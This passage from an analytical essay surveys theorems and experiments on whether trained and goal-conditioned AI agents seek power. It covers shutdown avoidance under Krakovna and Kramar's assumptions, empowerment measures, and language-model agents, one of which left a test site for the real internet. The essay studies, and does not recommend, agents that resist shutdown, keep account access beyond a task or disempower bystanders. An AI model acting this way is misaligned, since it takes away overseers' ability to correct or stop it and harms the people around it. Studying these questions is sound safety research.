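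An actual learning algorithm might not take advantage of this. DQN, an influential algorithm from 2015, scored zero on the game in published tests, which means it never got even the first key. The rewards for items therefore couldn't affect what it learned, and it would stay in the first room whatever they were. A better algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword. Its agent would stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which was worth more, so swapping the two rewards would retarget it. Go-Explore, which finally solved the game, is probably even more retargetable.

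Turner and Tadepalli generalise from this comparison. A learning algorithm is useful if it can train agents for many tasks, so they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable and a larger share of the agents they train to seek power. They say the agents of 2022 were not dangerous in this way because those agents could not yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist being switched off. They call the general claim speculation and support it with a semi-formal analysis of the game, without new training runs.

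The claim is plausible, but the example supports it only in a limited sense. The agent trained with DQN stays in the first room even when a sword outside is worth more than the key. The agent trained with the better algorithm leaves only when the more valuable item is outside. Across all settings of the rewards, the second agent leaves more often, entirely because it is better at getting what the rewards favour. If an even better algorithm produced an agent that left when the rewards gave it no reason to, the theorem would not explain why.

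### When a user supplies the goal

Applying the theorem to a goal-conditioned policy is an inference from Turner and Tadepalli's work, not part of it. They vary the parameter of a decision procedure, or the reward function that a training process receives. They treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. With a goal-conditioned policy, training is over and the policy's parameters are fixed, but the user's command varies.

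The proof also works in this case, because it requires only a set of settings that one can rearrange and a probability of each outcome under each setting. If Pac-Man always starts from the same position, the policy π(a | s, g) determines how likely he is to end up dead, with the cherry or with the apple after each command g. If the possible commands are to die, to eat the cherry and to eat the apple, and the agent carries out each one competently, then swapping the command to die with either of the others turns death into survival. The policy is therefore two-fold retargetable from death to survival, and survival is the likelier outcome under two of the three commands. If the agent accepted only the commands to die and to eat the cherry, there would be only one such swap, and the theorem would guarantee this for only half of the commands.

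The theorem gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, and the same is true of commands. A competent agent's actual survival rate depends on the goal distribution:

```
survival rate = 1 − p(die)
```

The agent dies every time users command it to. With the same policy, it survives in two thirds of episodes if users give the three commands equally often, but in 10% if they command death 90% of the time.

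Other agents can satisfy the theorem's inequality too. An agent that ignores its command and picks one of the three outcomes at random is more likely to survive than to die under every command, and so is an agent that always survives. Neither has any command under which death is more likely, so there is nothing to retarget, and both count as retargetable trivially. Their survival rates are nonetheless very different from those of the competent agent:

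| Agent | Survival when all three commands are equally common | Survival when 90% of commands are to die | Survival when the command is to die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries out its command | 67% | 10% | 0% |
| Picks an outcome at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always survives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column corresponds to q₀ in the wood example, the rate at which an agent pursues a means that does not serve its goal. The random agent has a high rate in that column despite having no preference for survival, so it helps to check how often each agent completes its task as well. The random agent carries out a third of its commands. The agent that always survives can carry out every command and fails only when told to die, as one would expect from a standing drive to survive.

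The theorem therefore describes a statistical pattern across commands, and competence at those commands is enough to produce it. The pattern can be mistaken for a drive to survive because people seldom tell agents to destroy themselves. If the command to die comes up in 1% of episodes, a perfectly obedient agent survives in the other 99%. Someone who watched 50 episodes would have a 61% chance of never seeing it die.

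Some commands give an agent the same reward whether or not it survives after carrying them out. If Pac-Man is commanded to eat the nearest pellet and the episode's reward depends on nothing else, meeting a ghost afterwards makes no difference. The theorem leaves such ties out of its count, but Agent B kept gathering wood in cases like these because doing so didn't reduce its reward. To predict what an agent will do under such a command, we need to know what habits it picked up in training.

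Turner and colleagues also define power for agents that cannot find the best policy for every goal. It would be odd to say that someone has the power to win the lottery just because they could in principle buy the winning ticket. They therefore describe an agent by a function that takes a reward function as input and returns the best policy the agent knows for it, which is the closest they come to a goal-conditioned policy. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five states, two of which it can reach only by picking exactly the right action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 while it still acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five. Training an agent on more goals can thus make it more powerful in this sense without it acquiring any resources, because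 it becomes more competent at pursuing whichever goal comes next.

Turner has since become more critical of the theorems about optimal policies. In a note added in 2023 to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner stands by the mathematics but considers it practically irrelevant to AI alignment, because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) sketches a scenario close to the one Ngo and colleagues raise, in which agents trained on many tasks come to value survival and resources in themselves. Such an agent would want to survive even when told to die, which could not be established by counting how many commands favour survival. Turner thought the scenario too specific to come true in detail.

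## From most possible goals to one trained agent

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a tendency across the space of goals is not a fact about any particular agent. Predicting what a trained agent will do also requires a premise about which goals training instils. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training picks a goal at random from all the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They prove that an agent with such a goal will probably avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation.

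### Goals that fit the training data

In CoinRun, an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far end could be pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Both goals fit everything it did in training. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the agent's action is the best one under that function. States the agent never visited can have almost any reward.

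In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a new state where one action is certain to lead to shutdown and the others keep it running. The shutdown state is also new to the agent. If the agent stays on, it can reach other new states, some of which are recurrent, meaning it can keep returning to them. The simplest example is a room it can stay in.

The agent collects the shutdown reward once and the room's reward on every visit. What matters is the expected number of visits to the room, with later visits discounted:

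```
V = E[ Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) · (1 if the agent is in the room at step t, otherwise 0) ]
```

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either shut down or step into a room and stay there. If its goal assigns a one-time reward of 1 to shutdown and 0.05 to each step in the room, shutdown is worth 1 and the room is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, the room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and shutdown is worth 0.05, so the agent stays on. Neither shutdown nor the room came up in training, so both goals fit the training data equally well.

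The same swap works for other non-negative rewards whenever V is above 1. If shutdown was the better choice before the swap, its reward must have been higher than the room's. After the swap, the room has the higher reward, and the agent can collect it more than once. V may be below 1 for a distant room. If the agent needs 30 steps to get there, V is 0.47 with γ = 0.9 but about 75 with γ = 0.99, so more rooms meet the condition for a more patient agent.

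If n rooms qualify, each provides its own swap. The resulting goals all differ, because each swap puts the high shutdown reward in a different room. The theorem on retargetability then applies, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, leaving ties aside:

| Rooms that qualify (n) | Goals that avoid shutdown, at least | Goals that choose shutdown, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
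| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

The actual share can be much higher than the theorem guarantees. With one adjacent room, γ = 0.9 and two independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent shuts down only if the shutdown reward is more than ten times the room's. It therefore stays on in 95% of cases, while the theorem guarantees only 50%. The share is this high because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If it kept receiving that reward at every step after shutdown, as in the earlier model by Turner and colleagues, it would stay on in exactly 50% of cases.

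### Testing the assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, which they hope later work will relax:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- training picks that goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the discount factor is high;
- the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation.

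Finiteness is a mild idealisation, and a high discount factor is reasonable for an agent that carries out long tasks. The ban on negative rewards matters more than it seems to. Suppose the agent receives −0.1 for each step in the room and −0.5 once for shutting down. With γ = 0.9, staying in the room totals −1, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, staying totals −5 and shutting down gives −0.1, so the agent has even more reason to shut down. Negative rewards like these are common in training on many goals. The robot arm that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained received −1 for every step until it succeeded, and an agent that had learned to avoid such a penalty might prefer to end early.

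Broad training makes it less likely that an agent will face a new situation from which it can't reach a familiar one. For example, an agent that has worked in forests, warehouses and kitchens will rarely be somewhere with no path to any of them. Shutdown may also be familiar. If the agent was sometimes commanded to switch itself off during training, its behaviour under those commands limits what reward the shutdown state can have, and the swap may no longer be allowed.

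The proof also requires a condition that is not on the list, which is that the agent cannot reach the new rooms from any training state. If it could, a large reward in a new room might have made its behaviour in training a mistake, and the swapped goal would then not be training-compatible. A weaker version of the result could still hold when some new rooms are reachable, if it counted only the rooms whose rewards can change while the goal stays training-compatible.

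For language-model agents, the answer depends on what counts as a state. If a state is the whole transcript so far, nearly every long task soon reaches a new one. But the transcript only grows, so the agent can never return to an earlier state, which means there are no recurrent states and n is zero. If a state is instead the condition of the outside world, such as the files in a folder, the agent can return to it but has probably seen many similar folders in training.

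The uniform draw is harder to defend. In CoinRun, the training-compatible set contains a huge number of goals that agree on the training levels and assign arbitrary rewards everywhere else. If training drew from this set uniformly, agents should pursue all sorts of unrelated goals on new levels, but in the experiments they usually ran to the end of the level. Training seems to favour goals tied to whatever regularly accompanied reward, and this bias could make shutdown avoidance more or less common than the theorem suggests. The bound also stays the same whether the agent trained on one level or a million, provided that the new situation is cut off from all of them, which is odd if more varied training teaches an agent anything about unfamiliar places.

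Krakovna and Kramar don't need to predict exactly which goal the agent will have, however. Many different goals would lead it to avoid shutdown, so their conclusion could hold even if training makes some goals much more likely than others. But one would have to show that it holds for the distribution of goals that training actually produces.

The theorem requires a single learned goal, which an agent that receives its goal as an input may not have. The agent can formally be given one by treating each pair of situation and command as one state and defining one reward function over all the pairs. But if that function is drawn uniformly, the rewards in an unfamiliar warehouse are independent of the command. If the agent has obeyed "switch yourself off" a thousand times in forests and then hears it in that warehouse, with nine qualifying rooms, the theorem would imply that it disobeys under at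 least 90% of the compatible goals.

If real agents behaved that way, they would have something very like a standing drive to stay switched on. But the prediction assumes that obedience in forests has no bearing on obedience in warehouses, and training on many commands is meant to make obedience carry over. Only experiments can show whether it does. Turner's objection to the earlier theorems, that reward functions are not goals, also applies here.

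### When a useful means is worth pursuing

Several philosophers have questioned the step from usefulness to behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: having the means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue it.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

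Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the law also matter to him. Similarly, an AI agent might consider power useful but not worth the harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise argue that countries may seek power without wiping out every competitor.

To have a standing drive, an agent must pursue something even when its goal doesn't need it, and none of Thorstad's three claims covers this requirement. Agent A gathers wood in most of its episodes, but only when its goal needs it, so it has no drive to gather wood. An agent could also have a standing drive that is far from catastrophic, such as always picking up a few spare logs.

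Thorstad also objects to counting rearranged goals. Suppose designers replace the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either most agents would go, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

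Krakovna and Kramar's bound has the same weakness. Dividing one room into nine identical cubicles raises the guaranteed share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown from 50% to 90%, though it gives the agent nothing it would be likely to care about. The real world surely does offer an agent genuinely different futures if it stays on, as a defender of the theorem can reply, but the relevant n is then the number of differences that matter to the agent, which depends on its goals.

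Thorstad's other example is a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping those values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options cuts the share of rearrangements in which helping is best from a half to a quarter, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous. Thorstad thinks an agent that is good at learning values and has reasonable training is in a similar position.

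This is a strong objection to the uniform draw. However, the objection assumes that good values extend to unfamiliar cases, as a decent person's do when they meet a stranger, and Thorstad has little direct evidence for that. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, the model rejected giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but an agent could act differently during a long task.

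### Random desires and their biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. The model gives each possible course of the world a value drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, with the same average for every course. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, so it is no more likely to prefer acquiring resources than not acquiring them.

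With three or more actions, some can still be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a guaranteed outcome can be extremely good or extremely bad. The best of several options is usually an extreme one. The effect can be small. In Gallow's three-action example, the agent chooses the actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias may even make seeking power less likely, since an agent can't easily foresee what it would do after improving its own mind.

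An agent with random desires also tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. Today's prize is the best of the ten for a tenth of random desires, so the agent waits 90% of the time. This matches the n/(n + 1) bound with n = 9.

The 90% figure depends on the ten values being independent. If the agent valued the nine later prizes equally, it would wait only half the time. Gallow thinks the natural objection is to how the model distributes probability over desires, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. The biases can also conflict, as when the action that leads to more choices is also less predictable. Gallow was asked about such a case and had no idea which bias would be stronger.

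Wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so, all else equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Gallow supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of one's own desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits it to the first prize. Keeping them allows two outcomes and changing them allows one, so if the three outcomes have random values, keeping them is best two thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes even this item. It argues that abandoning a goal does not make an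 agent fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by then it no longer has the abandoned goal.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent means. He also considers agents with random goals, but does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, called lotteries. If one choice makes available every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the first choice. If the first choice extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability to an outcome it prefers, the agent will almost certainly take it.

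Survival roughly fits this definition. An agent that stays on can choose to do nothing, which usually leads to whatever would have happened without it, so staying on takes no options away. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it.

Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow's agent may care how an outcome came about, so no two actions lead to exactly the same outcome. For example, it might prefer not to interrupt its calculation of π to collect resources. In Tarsney's model, different actions can have the same outcome. Training is usually closer to Tarsney's model, because it rewards an agent for where the box ends up and not for how it got there. However, if there is a penalty for each step, the route matters too.

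Most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An easily pleased agent values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0.

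| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily pleased | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent should choose the option that rules out the bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent should choose the one that makes the good outcome more likely. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, escapes this problem because no alternative would serve an agent's goals better. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about AI agents with a real chance of such power than about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life. But even near-absolute power is worth little to an agent that already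 expects to do well. For example, if an agent told to stand on a hill scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and would succeed 99.9% of the time anyway, extra power could raise its expected score by at most 0.001.

### What to look for in a trained agent

None of these writers thinks the usefulness of power is enough to predict what a particular agent will do. Thorstad wants assumptions about how the agent learns and what it learned from. Gallow calls for empirical work on the desires AI systems have, if they have any. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI agents are close to random. They differ more over how much one can say before that evidence is available. Tarsney also argues that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

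Experimenters could test Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions directly. They could train many agents separately on a wide range of commands, put each in an unfamiliar place, command it to switch off, and vary the number of rooms it could visit instead. If the uniform draw is a good description, at least half of the agents should disobey when there is one room and at least 90% when there are nine. If the agents have learned to follow commands in general, nearly all of them should switch off however many rooms there are.

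To answer Thorstad's question, experimenters would need to set up cases where staying on or gathering resources harms something else the agent was trained to respect, and measure how much harm it accepts. For Gallow's question, they would need to compare separately trained agents to see which outcomes they favour, and whether agents that like one outcome also like similar ones. To test Tarsney's account, they could offer an agent extra control if it gives something up, both when its task is nearly certain to succeed and when it is likely to fail. An agent that seeks power only as a means should give up much less when success is nearly certain. If it gives up just as much, it probably values the control for some other reason.

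## Empowerment: when many goals reward keeping options open

Testing whether an agent will give something up for extra control requires a way to measure control. Turner's measure, power, depends on which reward functions one averages over. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that needs no reward functions. It is closely related to training on many goals, because an agent that gets better at reaching whatever goal it receives also gains control in roughly this sense. Such training can make an agent seek control if its goal arrives late or may change, but it doesn't if the agent knows its goal from the start.

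### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is a kind of mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone draws one of four equally likely cards, two red and two black. It takes two yes-or-no questions to identify the card, so its entropy, or uncertainty, is 2 bits. Learning the colour leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the card and its colour share 1 bit of mutual information. In general,

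```
I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)
```

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message, and the state that follows is what comes out at the other end. The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the agent's actions could carry about where it ends up:

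```
E(s) = max over ω of I(A; S' | s)
```

A is a sequence of K actions, S' is the state after the last of them, and ω gives the probability of choosing each sequence. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that if the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in K steps. An agent that can reach four states has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent that can reach only one has 0 bits.

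Empowerment counts only the outcomes an agent can choose between. If a floor is so slippery that every action sends the agent to one of the same four squares at random, the agent's empowerment is 0 bits, even though it could end up in any of them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) add that the agent must also be able to sense the effects of its actions.

Omohundro or Bostrom would expect an agent to seek many of the states with high empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende estimated empowerment over five steps in small grid worlds, using only images of the grid. Empowerment was low beside walls and around a fixed box, but high around a box that the agent could push. In a world with a locked door, it was highest near the key until the agent picked up the key, and then highest near the door.

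### How goal reaching raises mutual information

The mutual information between a goal-conditioned agent's goal and its final state measures how much an observer who sees only that state can learn about the goal. Let G be a goal drawn from the goal distribution p(g), and let S_T be the agent's final state. The mutual information I(G; S_T) is the observer's uncertainty about G before seeing S_T, minus the uncertainty that remains afterward.

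The remaining uncertainty is usually hard to calculate, because it depends on the true probability of each command given the final state, p(g | s_T). Researchers therefore replace this probability with an approximation, q(g | s_T), which gives a lower bound:

```
I(G; S_T) = H(G) − H(G | S_T)
          = H(G) + E[ log p(g | s_T) ]
          ≥ H(G) + E[ log q(g | s_T) ]
```

The inequality holds because the gap between the last two lines is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is never negative. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It follows that no approximation can beat the true probabilities on average when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

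If the designer fixes p(g), then H(G) is a constant, and training can raise the bound only through its second term. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out what happens if q is a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on the final state. The observer then guesses that the goal was probably close to where the agent stopped, and

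```
log q(g | s_T) = −‖g − s_T‖² / (2σ²) + constant
```

Maximising this means minimising the squared distance to the goal, which is an ordinary goal-reaching reward. Standard goal-conditioned training therefore maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between goals and states.

Suppose there are four equally likely goals, and the agent reaches the right one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The mutual information is 1.15 bits, out of a possible 2. An agent that always succeeds gets the full 2 bits. So does an agent that consistently mixes up the goals, going to the second when told the first, to the third when told the second, and so on. Its final state still identifies the command perfectly. The bell curve rules out this kind of mix-up, because the observer expects the goal to be where the agent stopped.

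Choi and colleagues also let training adjust q. In one experiment, an agent pushed a point mass around while random gusts disturbed it in one direction. The learned width was 0.37 in the calm direction and 1.65 in the windy one, so errors in the calm direction reduced the reward more. In a version with ten dimensions, the agent reached its targets in a calm dimension faster than an agent trained with equal widths. The adjusted reward gave more weight to the directions the agent could control, although the original goals had weighted all directions equally.

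They also adapted hindsight relabelling to goals that are abstract codes, whose meaning the agent works out during training. After each episode, the algorithm relabels it with a code that has high probability under q given the final state. With 1,000 codes and a simulated humanoid, this raised q's accuracy at identifying the right code from 10% to 76%, but with a simulated ant, accuracy rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%. A very flexible q can also inflate the bound by picking up tiny differences between nearly random states, and they found that forcing q to vary smoothly helped.

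*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) also adjusts p(g) during training. If the designer's set of goals is too small, the agent learns fewer skills than it could, and if it is too large, the agent can't reach many of the goals. The method therefore expands the region it draws goals from as long as the agent can reach them, which raises H(G). It also stacks several goal-conditioned policies, each setting subgoals for the one below.

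With four levels, a simulated ant learned to reach targets across an area of 800 by 800 units, some of them more than 13 minutes away. Earlier methods had covered a 4 by 4 area and part of a 30 by 30 area. The method needs a model of the environment, and it would not work well in a maze because the region of goals has to be a box. Training rewards this ant for having more goals within reach, but the ant achieves this by becoming more competent at travelling far from where it starts.

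### Having control without seeking it

The mutual information between goals and final states measures how much control an agent has from its starting state. An agent can raise it without moving to states with more options, and moving to such states can lower it.

Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. The small room contains one goal state and the large room contains four. All five goals are equally likely, and the agent learns its goal in the corridor. A competent agent enters the small room in a fifth of its episodes and always reaches its goal. Its mutual information is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the most that five goals allow. Yet when it enters the small room, its empowerment there is 0 bits, while in the large room it would have been 2 bits. An agent that always chose the large room could finish in only four places, so its mutual information would be at most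 2 bits, and it would fail whenever its goal was in the small room.

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, distinguish two ways of using empowerment that correspond to these two agents. One is to follow a policy whose actions have high mutual information with the next state, and the other is to train a policy to move to states where empowerment is high. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction and notes that a state's empowerment depends on the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy.

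A designer can make an agent seek empowerment by rewarding it directly. Mohamed and Rezende rewarded agents only for empowerment, not for surviving, yet one built a wall to hold back lava that was flooding its maze, and another learned to run from a predator. Leibfried and colleagues added empowerment to the usual reward for simulated robots. This improved the robots' early performance, and their final performance was competitive with standard methods. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) used empowerment to encourage exploration.

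An agent trained with such a bonus has a reason to keep its options open even when its task doesn't require it, and the size of the bonus determines how much task reward it should give up to do so. It resembles Agent C, which valued wood as an end. Ordinary goal-conditioned training includes no such bonus, so a drive to keep options open would need another source.

### When the goal arrives late

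Now suppose the agent has to choose a room before it learns its goal. It will succeed with probability 0.8 in the large room and 0.2 in the small room. It should therefore always choose the large room, even though the goal will turn out to be in the small one in a fifth of episodes. In this setup, training that rewards only reaching the goal also rewards keeping options open.

In general, an agent that is still waiting for its goal should move to the state s with the highest value of

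```
Σ_g p(g) · V*_g(s)
```

where V*_g(s) is the best return it could get from s if its goal turned out to be g. This is an average optimal value, much like the power of Turner and colleagues, but they average over reward functions that an agent might have. Here the average is over goals the agent may actually receive, so it is simply the agent's expected return. An agent in this position seeks power, relative to p(g), because doing so is the best way to reach its goals.

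Power and empowerment can diverge, as the two rooms show:

| Measure | Small room | Large room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Power, if each state's reward is random and independent | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of success, if all five goals are equally common | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of success, if 60% of goals are in the small room | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Empowerment does not depend on how often each goal comes up, so it favours the large room even in the last row, where the agent should choose the small one. Turner makes a different objection, that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon. With a horizon of five steps, a door six steps away adds nothing to an agent's empowerment, however many rooms lie behind it. Power uses the agent's own discount factor instead.

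The agent's competence matters too. If it could reach a given goal in the large room only 20% of the time, its chance of success there would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the small room would be slightly better. If the agent could wait in the corridor until it learned its goal, it should, because it would then always succeed. Waiting, or asking the user what they want, is often the simplest way to keep options open.

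Goals that may change have a similar effect. Suppose the user tells the agent to reach the goal in the small room, but there is a probability c that, after the doors lock, the user replaces that goal with one picked at random from the five. The agent's chance of success is 1 − 0.8c in the small room and 0.8c in the large one. The agent should therefore choose the large room only if c is above 62.5%.

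But keeping options open often means giving up much less reward than that. Suppose a key in the corridor opens both doors, and picking it up reduces the agent's reward by 0.02. With the key, an agent in the small room can still reach the other goals if the command changes. If that happens with probability c, the key raises the agent's chance of success by 0.8c, so it is worth picking up when c is above 2.5%. An agent trained with a user who changes 5% of commands should pick it up every time, even when its current command doesn't require a key.

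Judged only by that command, this agent has a standing drive to get keys. But it may want the key only because the command could change, much as an agent that keeps its wood between episodes has reason to stock up for the next goal. To tell the difference, an experimenter could train agents with some commands marked as final and others not. An agent that leaves the key behind when the command is final is showing shared competence, while one that still takes it has kept the habit after it stopped being useful.

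The second outcome seems more likely if the agent could not tell during training whether a command was final. Taking the key every time would then have been the best policy, so training would not have taught the agent when to leave it. Unlike the mouse that ran to the corner, this agent could acquire its habit even if training worked perfectly. We can work out from this what training would reward, but we need experiments to find out how far the habit would carry over to settings where commands never change.

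In most goal-conditioned training, the agent receives its goal at the start of an episode and the goal doesn't change, so the problem does not arise. It matters more for language-model agents, because people often give them vague instructions and then change their minds. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder may later want a deleted file back, and an agent that kept a backup will do better. The same reasoning could favour keeping access to an account after finishing the task that required it, which users may like much less.

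### Keeping someone else's options open

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants is like the agent in the corridor. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's empowerment without guessing their goal. The method uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the person's current action and later states given how the person actually behaves. The original definition of empowerment depends instead on the best choice of actions the person could make.

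The paper proves that this objective is connected to the person's reward. Suppose the rewards a person might care about are uniformly distributed, every state is reachable, and the horizon is long enough. Then

```
√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) · (average reward)
```

where β measures how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.72. Increasing the person's empowerment therefore raises a minimum on their reward, averaged over everything they might want. The guarantee does not apply to each goal separately, so an assistant could satisfy it while making one person's actual goal harder to reach.

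The researchers tested the method with simulated people. In a grid world where the assistant could move blocks out of the way, the method did about as well as an older empowerment method when there were two blocks. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that tried to infer the person's reward.

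People do not always want more options. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might discourage them from having one.

Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce someone else's, for example when a box moved out of one person's path blocks another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to grid worlds in which an assistant could move boxes to increase a user's empowerment. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions.

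The assistant's objective didn't include the bystander, so the harm itself earned it no reward. The rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and more capable assistants did not always cause more harm. An agent that keeps its own options open could harm other people in the same way, since space and resources are limited.

### Empowerment in language-model agents

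Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation of existing programs was, then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer had a choice to make.

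In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an ordinary model limited to short suggestions. The assistant made fewer suggestions than the ordinary model (about 208 per person against 333), and the programmers accepted a larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). All the tests used competitive programming problems, and how predictable the text is gives only a rough measure of empowerment. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself instead of the user would create a general power-seeking agent.

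Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the empowerment of language-model agents without training the agents to increase it. Their method learns to predict later observations with and without knowing the agent's action, and estimates effective empowerment from the difference between the two predictions. In a small grid world, removing the prompt's instruction to reason before acting reduced the agent's empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

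They also tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four types of site, models with more empowerment generally earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. These figures are not very precise because there were only four models per site, and the correlation across all sites together was 0.39. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

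Some high empowerment scores had little to do with useful control. The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. High empowerment can therefore come from competence or from mistakes with varied results, so it is not good evidence of a drive unless one also looks at what the agent was doing.

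In Song and colleagues' most relevant experiment, an agent had to log in to a shop's administration page. The username and password were on a hidden page, and finding them earned no reward in itself. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't. The measure therefore identified the step that gave the agent access to much more of the site, and no one had to specify in advance that logging in was important.

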